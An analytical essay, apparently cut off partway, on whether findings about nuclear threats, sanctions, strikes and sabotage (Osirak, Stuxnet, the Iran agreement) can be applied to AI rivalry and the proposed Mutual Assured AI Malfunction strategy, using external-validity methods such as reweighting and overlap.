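# Whether Evidence from Nuclear Coercion and Sanctions Applies to Rivalry over AI

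## Coercion, arms limits and when a finding transfers

Coercion means using threats or limited harm to change what another state chooses to do. Governments have tried it on nuclear weapons programs for most of the nuclear age. They have threatened to bomb facilities, have cut off trade and finance, and have sabotaged equipment, either to win a signed agreement or as a substitute for one. In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) counts at least 21 occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Some strategists now want states to hold back dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) projects by threatening to sabotage them, and they draw on nuclear history because AI has so little history of its own.

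A finding that threats or sanctions made nuclear agreements more or less likely might not apply at all to two states that threaten each other's AI projects. An enrichment plant is usually a state facility with a narrow purpose, while an AI data center may belong to a company and serve millions of ordinary customers. Whether that difference matters is partly a general question about when evidence from one setting applies to another, and statisticians have answered much of it.

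### The terms

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of coercive threat by their timing and by who has to make the first move. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep a rival from starting something. Under mutual assured destruction, for example, each superpower held back from a nuclear attack because the other would answer in kind. Compellence is a threat meant to make a rival stop or reverse something already under way. In October 1962, for example, President Kennedy sent the fleet to blockade Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union withdraw the missiles it had put there.

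To deter a rival, a state can set up its threat and wait, indefinitely if all goes well, whereas to compel one it has to start some action, set a deadline and make clear how much it wants. Schelling observed that a demand to "go back" raises the question "How far?" He also noticed that the distinction blurs when a threat is meant to make a rival discontinue an activity, such as overflights or a blockade. Such a threat has much in common with compellence, because the rival must change course and the threatener may have to act first. This applies to many of the AI projects that a state might want its rival to stop, because they are already running.

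Either kind of threat needs an assurance, a believable promise that a state which complies will escape the threatened harm. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling explained that the victim's suffering has to depend on its own behavior, because a victim that will suffer anyway has no reason to comply. In 2003 the United States and Britain worked hard to persuade Muammar Qaddafi that Libya would not suffer the same fate as Iraq if it gave up its nuclear program. He agreed, and eight years later American and British airpower helped to topple him. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* traces a state's ability to make such promises to its power and its reputation for restraint. Pauly adds that the steps a coercer takes to make its threat believable tend to make its promise less believable.

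Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that harm the target; the UN Security Council kept them on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War to make it disarm. A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability later, and American officials seriously considered one against China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. A surprise strike without a demand doesn't coerce its victim, who is given no choice to make, though threatening a strike can be coercion. Arms control means agreed limits between potential enemies on weapons, or on how they build, deploy or use them. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's missiles. For AI, the question is whether coercion makes such limits easier or harder to negotiate.

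Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a prominent plan for coercion over AI, though other strategists dispute much of it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, and they want states to make that prospect clear enough to deter such bids. The means range from espionage and covert tampering with training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) to open cyberattacks and, at worst, missile strikes on data centers. They liken the covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's enrichment program. They also claim that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, and that without the threat of force states will renege on treaties.

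### Four ways a new case can differ

External validity is how far a finding holds outside the cases that produced it. In 1963, Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley asked to which populations, settings, treatments and measured outcomes an effect extends, in a passage quoted in *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014). A finding about nuclear coercion can fail to apply to AI on any of these four counts.

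The nuclear cases and the AI rivalry involve different kinds of actors. Pauly studies four targets in depth: South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. All were far weaker than the United States, the main source of the pressure. The rivalry that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues is between the United States and China, and each can retaliate against the other.

The pressure itself also differs, and even within the nuclear record "sanctions" can mean different things. South Africa's leaders faced economic punishment over apartheid and over their bomb at the same time, and Pauly found in the regime's internal documents that they expected no relief from giving way on the nuclear issue alone. A researcher who counts this case as a failure of nuclear sanctions has measured the combined effect of both pressures. Covert damage to a training run is even less like nuclear sanctions, because a victim who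 mistakes the damage for a software fault doesn't know there is a demand to comply with.

Evidence about concessions applies to arms control only to the extent that the concessions come with limits inspectors can check. Pauly counts coercion as successful when the target changes its behavior, even in part. By that measure, the fear that spread after the 2003 invasion of Iraq worked on Iran, which scaled back its weapons work. But the concessions were partial, and the program moved underground and toward activities that Iran could more easily deny, so the episode rates much lower if the goal is verifiable limits. Iran's 2015 agreement with six powers, which included caps and added verification, rates well by either standard.

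Context is the setting of a case, including its period, institutions and kind of technology. In practice, a feature raises an actor problem if it varies among the past cases and a context problem if it doesn't. The governments that came under nuclear pressure ranged from apartheid South Africa to the Islamic Republic of Iran, so researchers can at least compare how different types of government responded. Because the technology hardly varies, they may learn a fair amount about types of government from the twenty-one nuclear episodes but almost nothing about types of technology.

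Findings can also stop applying as time passes. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, treats "temporal validity" as a form of external validity and argues that when the thing studied changes rapidly, outdated knowledge can become a large source of error. Munger was writing about social science in the age of the internet, but the worry applies with more force to AI, where a study of how governments respond to pressure could predate the systems those governments are now arguing over.

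Transferring the direction of an effect (whether threats help or hurt) from past cases to a new one requires weaker assumptions than transferring its size. If threats helped in every kind of past case, and the effect in the new case lies somewhere between the smallest and largest of those past effects, then threats help in the new case too, though we can't say exactly how much. But knowing the direction is rarely enough to choose a policy. A threat against data centers brings some risk of war, so a government would want to know whether it raises the probability of an agreement by twenty percentage points or by one.

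Pauly's argument for wider relevance is of this looser sort. He expects the signals that overcame mistrust in nuclear disputes, where the stakes were very high, to work in disputes with lower stakes, and he extends the logic as far as ransomware. That seems fair for ransomware but is shakier for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival's success in AI could threaten national survival, and if they are right, the stakes are no lower than in nuclear disputes.

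### Reweighting the record

Suppose that the effect of threats does vary by type of case, and that researchers know how. Then a simple correction exists. Pearl and Bareinboim introduce it with a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of some treatment in every age group. New York's population is older on average. To predict what the treatment would do there, take the result for each age group in Los Angeles, multiply it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up:

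$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the moderator, a feature that changes the size or direction of the effect (in this case age). The notation do(x) means that someone sets the treatment, as in an experiment, rather than observing who happened to get it. The asterisk marks the new setting. The effect is the treated result minus the untreated one, so the effect in the new setting is the average of the effects at each value of the moderator, weighted by how often that value occurs there.

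An invented example shows how much this can matter. Say that threats raise the chance of an arms agreement by 10 percentage points when the technology is narrow, with few civilian uses, and lower it by 5 points when civilians use the technology widely. Say also that 90% of past cases involve narrow technologies. The average effect in the record is then

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = +8.5 points.

Now take a setting where 90% of the cases involve widely used technologies:

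0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5 points.

Threats have the same effect as before in each type of case, and only the mix of cases has changed. An adviser who quoted the historical average would be off by 12 points and have the wrong sign. With these numbers, the average changes sign once widely used technologies make up more than two thirds of the cases.

The correction assumes that the effect at each value of the moderator is the same in both settings. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can fail when the moderator is only a stand-in for another variable. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers had recorded language proficiency but not age, and New Yorkers turned out to be more proficient. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers are no older and simply learn the language younger, but it needs adjusting if they are older. The proficiency data can't distinguish these cases. Researchers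 studying coercion run the same risk if they sort cases by something easy to code, such as whether a state or a company owns the project, when the response actually depends on the breadth of civilian use.

The formula also goes wrong when the treatment changes the moderator, because the weights must then reflect conditions after the treatment. Iran, for example, turned toward more deniable work under threat, so the pressure changed how exposed its program was. Similarly, if a government threatens a rival's data centers, the rival may scatter them before the two negotiate.

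All of this assumes that the effects in the historical record are known. Pearl and Bareinboim start from a randomized trial, but nobody randomized threats across nuclear programs. States choose whom to threaten, so even the +10 in the example would be in doubt if it were estimated from historical cases.

### When the record has a hole

Now change the invented record so that it contains no widely used technologies whatsoever. Its average is +10, and the formula needs a number that nobody has. Write u for the effect of threats on widely used technologies. The prediction for the new setting becomes

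0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × u = 1 + 0.9u.

If u is −5, the result is −3.5 as before, and if u is +10, the result is +10. Threats help on balance if u is above roughly −1.1, but the record contains no evidence on whether it is. Since a threat can't move a probability by more than 100 points in either direction, the result must lie between −89 and +91, a range too wide to be useful.

Statisticians call this a failure of overlap. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, splits the resulting error into two parts: the share of the new setting that the record leaves out, and how differently that missing part responds. In the example, using the historical +10 gives an error of 0.9 × (10 − u). Collecting more background data on the existing cases does not reduce either part.

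Huang uses the example of a trial of cash grants for young adults in northern Uganda. Among applicants, the grants raised vocational training by about 337 hours. When Huang reweighted the sample to resemble the region's wider population on traits such as age, gender, education and assets, the estimate fell to 207 hours. The estimated gain in earnings roughly halved, from 14,000 to 7,220 Ugandan shillings, and became too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But everyone in the trial had filled in a grant application and passed a screening, which many people in the region would never have done. The trial contains no evidence about those people, and that would be true even if the researchers had measured everyone's motivation perfectly.

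Researchers can limit the question to the part of the new setting that the record covers. For AI, that might mean specialized military systems under direct state control. This gives a defensible answer, but few people are asking that narrower question.

The alternative is to add assumptions openly and see what conclusions they support. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) addresses the common problem of having fewer settings than differences among them. The paper applies its framework to microcredit. Trials in six countries give at most five independent comparisons, but the paper's model for predicting the effect in Bosnia has nine terms for the lending environment, so at least four combinations of those terms stay undetermined. Larger trials in the same six countries would make each country's estimate more precise but would still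 leave those combinations undetermined. The nuclear record has a severe form of this problem because all its episodes, whether there are 21 or 210, concern one technology.

Their method replaces the missing number with a range. Suppose the record in the invented example holds two technologies. Threats add 10 points for one that is narrow and state-run, and subtract 5 for one that is widely used and privately built. Wide use and private ownership together account for the 15-point drop, but the record doesn't show how much is due to each. The effect for a technology that is widely used and state-run could therefore be anything. If the effects of the two features add up and neither can exceed 10 points in either direction, wide use must account for between 5 and 10 of the 15 points, which puts the answer between 0 and +5. If the limit is 12 points instead, the range becomes −2 to +7, so threats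 could either help or backfire.

Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding such restrictions one at a time and reporting how each changes the range. For AI, the restrictions would be guesses, but readers can dispute a stated guess much more easily than an adviser's unstated assumption that u equals +10.

### Five differences to test

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and defends the practice. Hatz argues that nuclear history gives researchers concepts for thinking about strategy, examples of approaches that failed, and evidence that governments once seriously discussed proposals that would normally look extreme. These uses do not require AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely, but predicting whether threats will help or hurt an AI agreement does require some resemblance, at least in the features that change how states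 respond. Hatz also collects critics' objections to the analogy, including that AI is general-purpose, that it has many non-state developers, that it is hard to detect, and that its development is fast and uncertain.

Five differences between AI and nuclear technology seem most likely to affect whether a finding transfers. First, civilians use AI widely, so a threat to a data center can also threaten every business that depends on it. Second, private companies build most AI, while a coercer usually addresses its demands to a government. Third, AI runs on compute, the commercial chips and data centers used to train and operate models, and how widely these are spread affects both what a rival can attack and what an inspector can count. Fourth, AI changes fast enough that a threat or a treaty may be aimed at outdated systems. Fifth, there are few comparable arms agreements to learn from. That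 shortage would be a problem even if AI resembled nuclear technology fairly well, because a handful of agreements can't separate the effects of civilian use, private ownership, compute and speed.

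## What studies of nuclear threats, sanctions and strikes found

Political scientists have studied three kinds of pressure in some depth: threats of force by nuclear-armed states, economic sanctions, and physical attacks on nuclear programs. Comparing their success rates would not show which works best, because the studies define success differently. In some, pressure succeeds only if the target meets every demand before anyone uses force, while in others partial compliance or a delay of a few years in getting a bomb is enough. Hardly any were designed to count signed limits on weapons.

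### Threats from nuclear-armed states

*Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) tested whether governments are more likely to give way to threats from states with nuclear weapons. It used 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each, the challenger demanded a material change in the status quo and threatened military force, either in words or through moves such as troop maneuvers. Some threats came from several states at once, so the 210 episodes contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs. A threat counted as successful only if the target voluntarily met every demand and the challenger used no force.

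By that standard, challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time and challengers without them 32%. Nuclear challengers succeeded only 16% of the time against targets without nuclear weapons, where their advantage should have been greatest. After adjusting for the conventional military balance, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated success rates of 29% for nuclear challengers and 41% for non-nuclear challengers, a gap that could be due to chance. Looser definitions of success, which allowed some fighting or partial compliance, produced similar results.

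Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are poor tools for getting what states usually demand. Nobody can use them to take a disputed city intact or rescue hostages. A state that used them over anything short of its own survival would also face sanctions, isolation and new alliances against it, and its targets know this. In 1968 North Korea seized an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*. American threats failed to get the ship released, although North Korea had no nuclear weapons and would have lost little by returning it.

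The 20% success rate comes from only ten successes in 49 cases. Even if those cases were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 34%. They aren't independent, since the failed demand that Serbia stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo is counted as three failures, one each for the United States, Britain and France. Counting only the main challenger in each episode barely changes the results, but it leaves even fewer nuclear cases. The data can rule out a large nuclear advantage in this kind of dispute, but they don't show that nuclear weapons are a handicap.

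Other researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Winning with the Bomb*, examined international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail when the opponent had no nuclear weapons, and that such crises ended sooner. Kroenig (2013) reported that the state with the larger arsenal is more likely to win even when both sides have one. He reasons that a state which expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalyzed Kroenig's data and found that the result did not hold under reasonable changes to the coding and the statistical model.

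Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as a case. Beardsley, Asal and Kroenig all used the International Crisis Behavior data set, in which about 85% of observations contain no coercive threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann give the example of a 1964 hostage crisis in the Congo, when the United States lent aircraft to a Belgian rescue operation and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The data set codes this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviet Union. Many studies also count the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory. The United States did win the war, but as a test of whether threats work without war, the case is a failure because Iraq had rejected the ultimatum to leave Kuwait.

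In Sechser's data, almost nothing predicts whether a threat succeeds, and in some of the models weaker states do better than strong ones. Kroenig took this as a sign that the cases were badly coded. It could also be a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the observed cases are not typical of all relevant cases. Weak states may make threats only when they expect to win, while strong states may often get their way without threatening anyone.

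Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states were picking harder fights. If they were, their demands should more often concern territory or the target's leadership, but only 51% did, against 72% for other challengers. This is some evidence against that kind of selection. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* argued that there may be another kind, because ambitious states and states in dangerous surroundings are more likely to build nuclear weapons. The two groups of challengers may therefore have differed before either made any threats. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, add that nuclear crises don't all work by the same logic, so it's unsurprising that the findings change with the choice of cases.

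A more basic problem is that most of these threats had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, except that the challenger owned some. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, searched for cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use a nuclear weapon if the demand was not met. They found ten, of which three worked at least in part: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

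Downes and Glaser think the outcome depends on whether the target saw the threat coming. A government that knows it might face a nuclear threat and stays in the dispute anyway probably cares a great deal about the issue. The balance of arsenals then stops predicting who wins, because both sides took it into account before they started. Japan had no chance to reconsider in 1945 because it didn't know the atomic bomb existed. Ten cases are far too few to confirm this, since three successes in ten would be consistent with a true success rate of either one in ten or six in ten. But the same reasoning applies to threats that don't involve nuclear weapons. When a threat is widely known in advance, the states that go ahead anyway are mostly those it could not have deterred.

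### What counts as a successful sanction

The usual estimate that economic sanctions work about a third of the time comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which covers 174 cases, beginning with the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the side imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A case could therefore count as a success if that side got only part of what it wanted and sanctions were a substantial cause but not the only one.

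Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* later extended the count to 224 episodes between 1914 and 2014. The totals below add up his figures for the whole period by the sender's goal.

| Goal of the sanctions | Episodes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 46 | 23 | 50% |
| Regime change and democratization | 90 | 29 | 32% |
| Weakening the target's military potential | 32 | 10 | 31% |
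| Other major policy changes | 36 | 10 | 28% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All | 224 | 76 | 34% |

The third row of the table is the closest match to arms restraint, though it also includes embargoes in major wars. Modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner, raise the headline success rate considerably. Sanctions succeeded in 46% of episodes where the two states had been on cordial terms and in 18% where relations had been antagonistic. In most of the successes between antagonistic states, someone also used or threatened force.

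Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined an earlier version of the data, which had 115 cases and 40 claimed successes. He accepted five of the successes, or about 4% of all the cases. He argued that force or the threat of it decided 18 of the other 35. He found no evidence in eight that the target had made the concession, six were not economic sanctions as he defined them, and three were impossible to judge. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original team, disputed the recount, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

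Most of this gap arises because Hufbauer's team asked whether sanctions had helped, while Pape asked whether they could succeed alone. Someone who plans to combine sanctions with threats of force, as Hendrycks and colleagues would for AI, won't learn much from Pape's five cases, because he deliberately excluded such combinations. Hufbauer's larger count includes them, but how much the sanctions contributed in each case is the case-study writer's judgment.

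Neither figure measures a causal effect, as a trial would. Suppose that sanctions appear to work in a third of disputes, but that the same third would have ended that way without them. The success rate is 33% and the effect is zero. The contribution score is meant to account for this case by case. It's hard to think of a better method for events that happened only once, but the score depends on guessing what a government would have done otherwise.

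A score also depends on when someone assigns it. In 2014 Hufbauer graded the sanctions on Iran's nuclear program a "marginal failure". He wrote that economic misery had helped elect a more moderate president who was willing to negotiate, but that Iran hadn't given up its nuclear ambitions. In 2015 Iran signed an agreement that capped its enrichment, and in 2018 the United States abandoned it. A researcher could have scored this case as a failure in 2014, a success in 2015 and neither in 2018.

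### States that never start

The list of imposed sanctions leaves out every case in which a threat was enough. Hufbauer and colleagues found 11 cases in which the sender threatened sanctions but never imposed them, and nine of those succeeded. They cautioned that these were easy victories over targets already inclined to change course. Hufbauer writes that in the 1970s the threat of sanctions alone dissuaded South Korea and Taiwan from pursuing nuclear arms.

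Eleven seems too low. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, searched news archives for threats as well as sanctions and found 1,412 cases. In 567 of them (40%), the sender only threatened. Not all of these threats succeeded, since a sender can lose interest, and the researchers close a case after a year without further mention of the threat. Nearly half of the 1,412 cases are also ordinary trade disputes. But a study of only the 845 cases of imposed sanctions leaves out some targets that gave in to the threat alone. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues attribute the conflicting findings about which features make sanctions work to this kind of selection and to results that change with the choice of statistical model.

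In the late 1970s, the US Congress wrote sanctions against proliferators into law, which made the threat of sanctions credible. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that sanctions since then have been ineffective at halting nuclear weapons programs already under way but have deterred other states from starting one.

Sanctions can fail in most cases where they are imposed even if the policy of threatening and imposing them prevents most bomb programs. In an invented example, 100 states would all start a bomb program if nobody discouraged them. A standing threat of sanctions deters 80. The other 20 go ahead, and because they want the bomb most or have the least to lose, imposing sanctions stops only two of them. Imposed sanctions therefore succeed 10% of the time, but the policy as a whole prevents or stops 82 of the 100 programs.

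The same 10% is also consistent with a much less effective policy. Suppose 75 of the 80 abstainers never wanted a bomb. Then only 25 states would have started without the threat, and the policy stopped 5 + 2 = 7 of them, or 28%. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know how many states would have started without the threat, and no one observed that.

Miller looked for evidence of the missing number in two comparisons, one over time and one between states. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states began weapons programs between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. This drop is weak evidence on its own because other things changed too. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the main suppliers of nuclear technology tightened their exports a few years later. The comparison between states is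 more convincing. The more a state depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain, and a worldwide change such as the treaty wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

But South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for protection as well as trade, and American policy put both military and economic support at stake. They may have feared losing an ally more than losing a market. Both had begun weapons work before they gave way, so pressure can stop a program already under way, at least when it comes from a patron the target can't easily do without.

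Even the larger data set can't show how many states the standing threat deterred, because Morgan and colleagues leave out states that simply comply with an existing law. As they point out, the United States has in a sense threatened every country in the world with sanctions if it explodes a nuclear device, and counting every year in which a country doesn't do so as a success would vastly overstate how well threats work. The rule is sensible for a data set, but it excludes the states that Miller's argument is about.

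### Strikes and sabotage

An attack on a nuclear facility doesn't need the target's cooperation, so researchers usually judge it by how long it delays the program. States have made such attacks since the Second World War, when the Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in Norway to slow German nuclear research. In *Attacking the Atom*, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann (2011) collected the known attacks in war and peace and examined whether they had slowed proliferation. They concluded that some had, but doubted that the conditions that helped the more successful attacks would often recur.

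The most debated attack is Israel's raid of June 1981, which destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad shortly before it was due to start operating. Iraq never got a bomb, but *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, found that its effort to build one intensified after the raid. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting toward a weapons option without a firm decision to build a weapon. Afterward, Saddam Hussein committed real resources to a secret weapons program based on enriching uranium. That route was slower and technically harder than using the reactor, and the program was badly run, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

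The raid on Osirak cut off one route to a bomb but gave Iraq a reason to pursue another faster. Whether that amounts to a delay depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor, which is unclear because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. The raid more clearly made inspection harder. Inspectors visited Osirak, a declared site, but the program that replaced it was hidden from them, and they uncovered its full extent only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) wants analysts to weigh inadvertent risks of this sort, as well as the chance of success, when they compare nonproliferation tools. Israel also bombed a similar reactor in the Syrian desert in 2007, but Syria did not rebuild it and was soon in a civil war. The two raids had very different results mostly because of how Iraq and Syria responded.

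Sabotage can damage a nuclear program without the visible destruction of an airstrike, and the attacker can avoid blame for a while. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Around the end of 2009, Iran took roughly a thousand centrifuges out of service. It replaced them within months and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing, so Stuxnet delayed the program only slightly.

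The sabotage may also have helped bring Iran to the negotiating table. A reply published alongside Hufbauer's essay credits the combination of economic pain, sabotage and cyber operations with doing so. If that's right, sabotage contributed to an arms agreement, which is the result that matters most for AI. The evidence is thin, however. Iran came to serious talks in 2013, after three years of much harsher financial sanctions and the election of a new president, and nobody has found a good way to separate the worm's effect from that of the sanctions. The same reply describes the sabotage as a way to slow the program while sanctions took effect, which would make it useful to a negotiator but not a source of leverage in itself.

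The value of a delay depends on how governments use the time. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, no agreement with Iraq followed, and the UN Security Council imposed limits only after the 1991 Gulf War. This may not matter much to a government that only wants delay. But a government that wants a rival to accept lasting limits could easily be worse off after a strike that delays the rival's program by five years and ends all inspection.

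### Three bargains made under pressure

North Korea, Libya and Iran each agreed to nuclear limits after coercion, and in all three cases the coercer also had to offer something.

In 1994 North Korea removed spent fuel containing extractable plutonium from its reactor at Yongbyon. The Clinton administration sought UN sanctions, and the Pentagon reviewed plans to bomb the site. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze its plutonium program under inspection in return for fuel oil, two civilian power reactors and steps toward normal relations.

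The freeze held for eight years, but North Korea was secretly acquiring uranium enrichment technology, which the freeze did not cover. The agreement fell apart after the United States confronted North Korea over this in 2002. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006, and by 2020 it was parading what appeared to be a large intercontinental missile. *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) reviews nearly three decades of sanctions on North Korea and credits them with limited success in the periods when they were combined with economic and political incentives. In the 1994 case, the threats and the offers came within months of each other, so the case alone can't show whether the threats or the fuel oil led North Korea to negotiate.

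Libya gave up more in exchange for fewer written promises. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, it announced that it would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Inspectors checked that it did so, and American transport planes took away the nuclear equipment. The talks had started around the time of the invasion of Iraq, and in October the United States and its allies had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, so fear evidently played some role. But Libya had offered to discuss its weapons programs as early as 1999, when it wanted sanctions lifted, and its nuclear program was so far from producing a bomb that Qaddafi wasn't giving up much.

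Libya also shows that a sanctions success in a data set may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Hufbauer and colleagues give the UN sanctions of 1992 a score of 12, comfortably a success, and estimate that they cost Libya 0.9% of its national product. But those sanctions were meant to make Qaddafi hand over suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, so the score is not evidence about nuclear disarmament.

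The Iranian case is the longest, and it includes every kind of pressure these studies cover. During the decade of sanctions before the 2015 agreement, Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. It accepted limits once the United States stopped insisting that it end all enrichment. Under the agreement, Iran removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges, kept its stock of enriched uranium below 300 kilograms and enriched to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that weapons designers want. It also gave inspectors wide access to its facilities. In return, it got relief from sanctions.

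In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the agreement, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and reimposed the sanctions, hoping for a stricter deal. A reviewer of Miller's book for H-Diplo/ISSF thought this showed how tempting it is to abandon commitments made by a president of the other party. On assurance, Miller (2019) advised governments to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful and to stop tying it to their other disputes with the same country. No stricter deal followed, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019 and to enrich uranium to 60% in 2021.

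The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that by June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That month Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites two days before a planned round of talks between Iran and the United States. American bombers then struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. The strikes severely damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but inspectors also lost their access as a result. In the following months the agency could not verify where the 60% material was, and in 2026 war broke out again.

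It's hard to draw a single conclusion about coercion from this history. Sanctions on Iran preceded the 2015 agreement, but harsher sanctions imposed while it was in force preceded its collapse. The difference seems to lie less in the amount of economic pain than in what was demanded and offered. The first round of pressure ended in a demand that Iran could meet on terms it could accept, while the second punished Iran when it was already complying. The 2025 strikes did more damage to centrifuges than Stuxnet had, but they left inspectors less able to see the uranium that mattered most.

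These three cases have the same problem as the sanctions data. They are famous because they ended in a bargain, so we can't tell from them how often pressure produces one. We would also need to look at disputes in which similar pressure produced no bargain, and at those in which a state accepted limits under little pressure.

### Compliance, agreement and the strength of the target

Few of these researchers measured whether coercion led to negotiated limits. Sechser and Fuhrmann measured full compliance with a demand. Among the failed demands on their list, the 1998 order that Iraq readmit weapons inspectors most resembles arms control. A few others concerned the location of weapons or fortifications, such as Israel's 1981 demand that Syria remove its missile batteries, but most were about territory, hostages or support for insurgents. Beardsley, Asal and Kroenig measured which side prevailed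 in a crisis. Miller measured whether a state started a weapons program, and the literature on strikes focuses on how long they delay such programs. Morgan and colleagues coded negotiated settlements, but the same code also covers settlements of other disputes, such as those over tariffs.

Partial compliance doesn't always bring verifiable limits closer. After 2003, for example, Iran moved to nuclear work that was easier to deny. The raid on Osirak and the 2025 strikes on Iran also left inspectors knowing less. Pressure can have no effect for a year or two and then help produce an agreement. Anyone who judged the pressure on Iran in 2014, a year before the nuclear agreement, would have considered it a failure.

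To measure the right outcome, a researcher would have to list disputes over weapons, including those in which no one made a threat, and record for each whether the parties agreed on limits, whether anyone could verify them, and how long the limits lasted. Duration would matter a great deal, since the Agreed Framework lasted eight years and the United States stayed in the Iran agreement for less than three.

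North Korea, Libya and Iran accepted limits on their nuclear programs without the United States accepting any on its own arsenal. Two rivals in AI would more likely both have to accept limits, as the superpowers did in their nuclear treaties. A state seeking mutual limits has to persuade its rival that it will keep to them itself, and threatening the rival's laboratories may make that harder.

The targets were also weak, especially in the sanctions record. Hufbauer and colleagues found that in the median case before 1985 the sender's economy was 45 times as large as the target's, and in the last 15 years of the 20th century it was 453 times as large. The American economy is about one and a half times the size of China's. Hufbauer did find that it makes little difference whether the sender is 10 times the target's size or 200 times, but this is weak evidence about a contest between near equals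 because the sender is far larger in both cases.

The opponents in cases of nuclear threats and strikes were only a little more evenly matched. Beardsley and Asal found an advantage for nuclear states facing opponents without nuclear weapons, but it shrinks or disappears when both sides have them. In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened China, which had a small nuclear arsenal, and Downes and Glaser count one success in two attempts. No state has carried out a peacetime strike on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed rival.

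The sanctions data occasionally include strong targets. The United States is the most frequent target in the data of Morgan and colleagues, with 103 cases, but so many of the cases in that set are trade disputes that this offers little guidance about national security. According to Hufbauer, the Soviet Union, China and modern Russia have all resisted Western sanctions on larger issues. These cases are few, but they resemble a rival in AI far more closely than Libya does.

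## Three views on applying this record to AI

Writers on AI strategy have drawn three conclusions from nuclear history. Some think it applies in substance, and that threats and inspections can work on AI much as they did on uranium. Others think the technologies differ too much for that. A middle group borrows concepts and warnings from the nuclear age but doesn't expect a measured effect, such as a success rate, to hold for AI. These writers often have different policies in mind (threats, inspections or export controls), and few ask directly whether threats bring a rival closer to signing an agreement.

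### The case that the record applies

Hendrycks and colleagues named their plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, so critics judged it by the conditions for mutual assured destruction, such as an arsenal that can survive a first strike. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that the parallel was only "pedagogical". They think the American effort to preempt Iran's nuclear program is a better comparison. Under MAIM, a state disables a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than retaliating after an attack as it would under mutual assured destruction.

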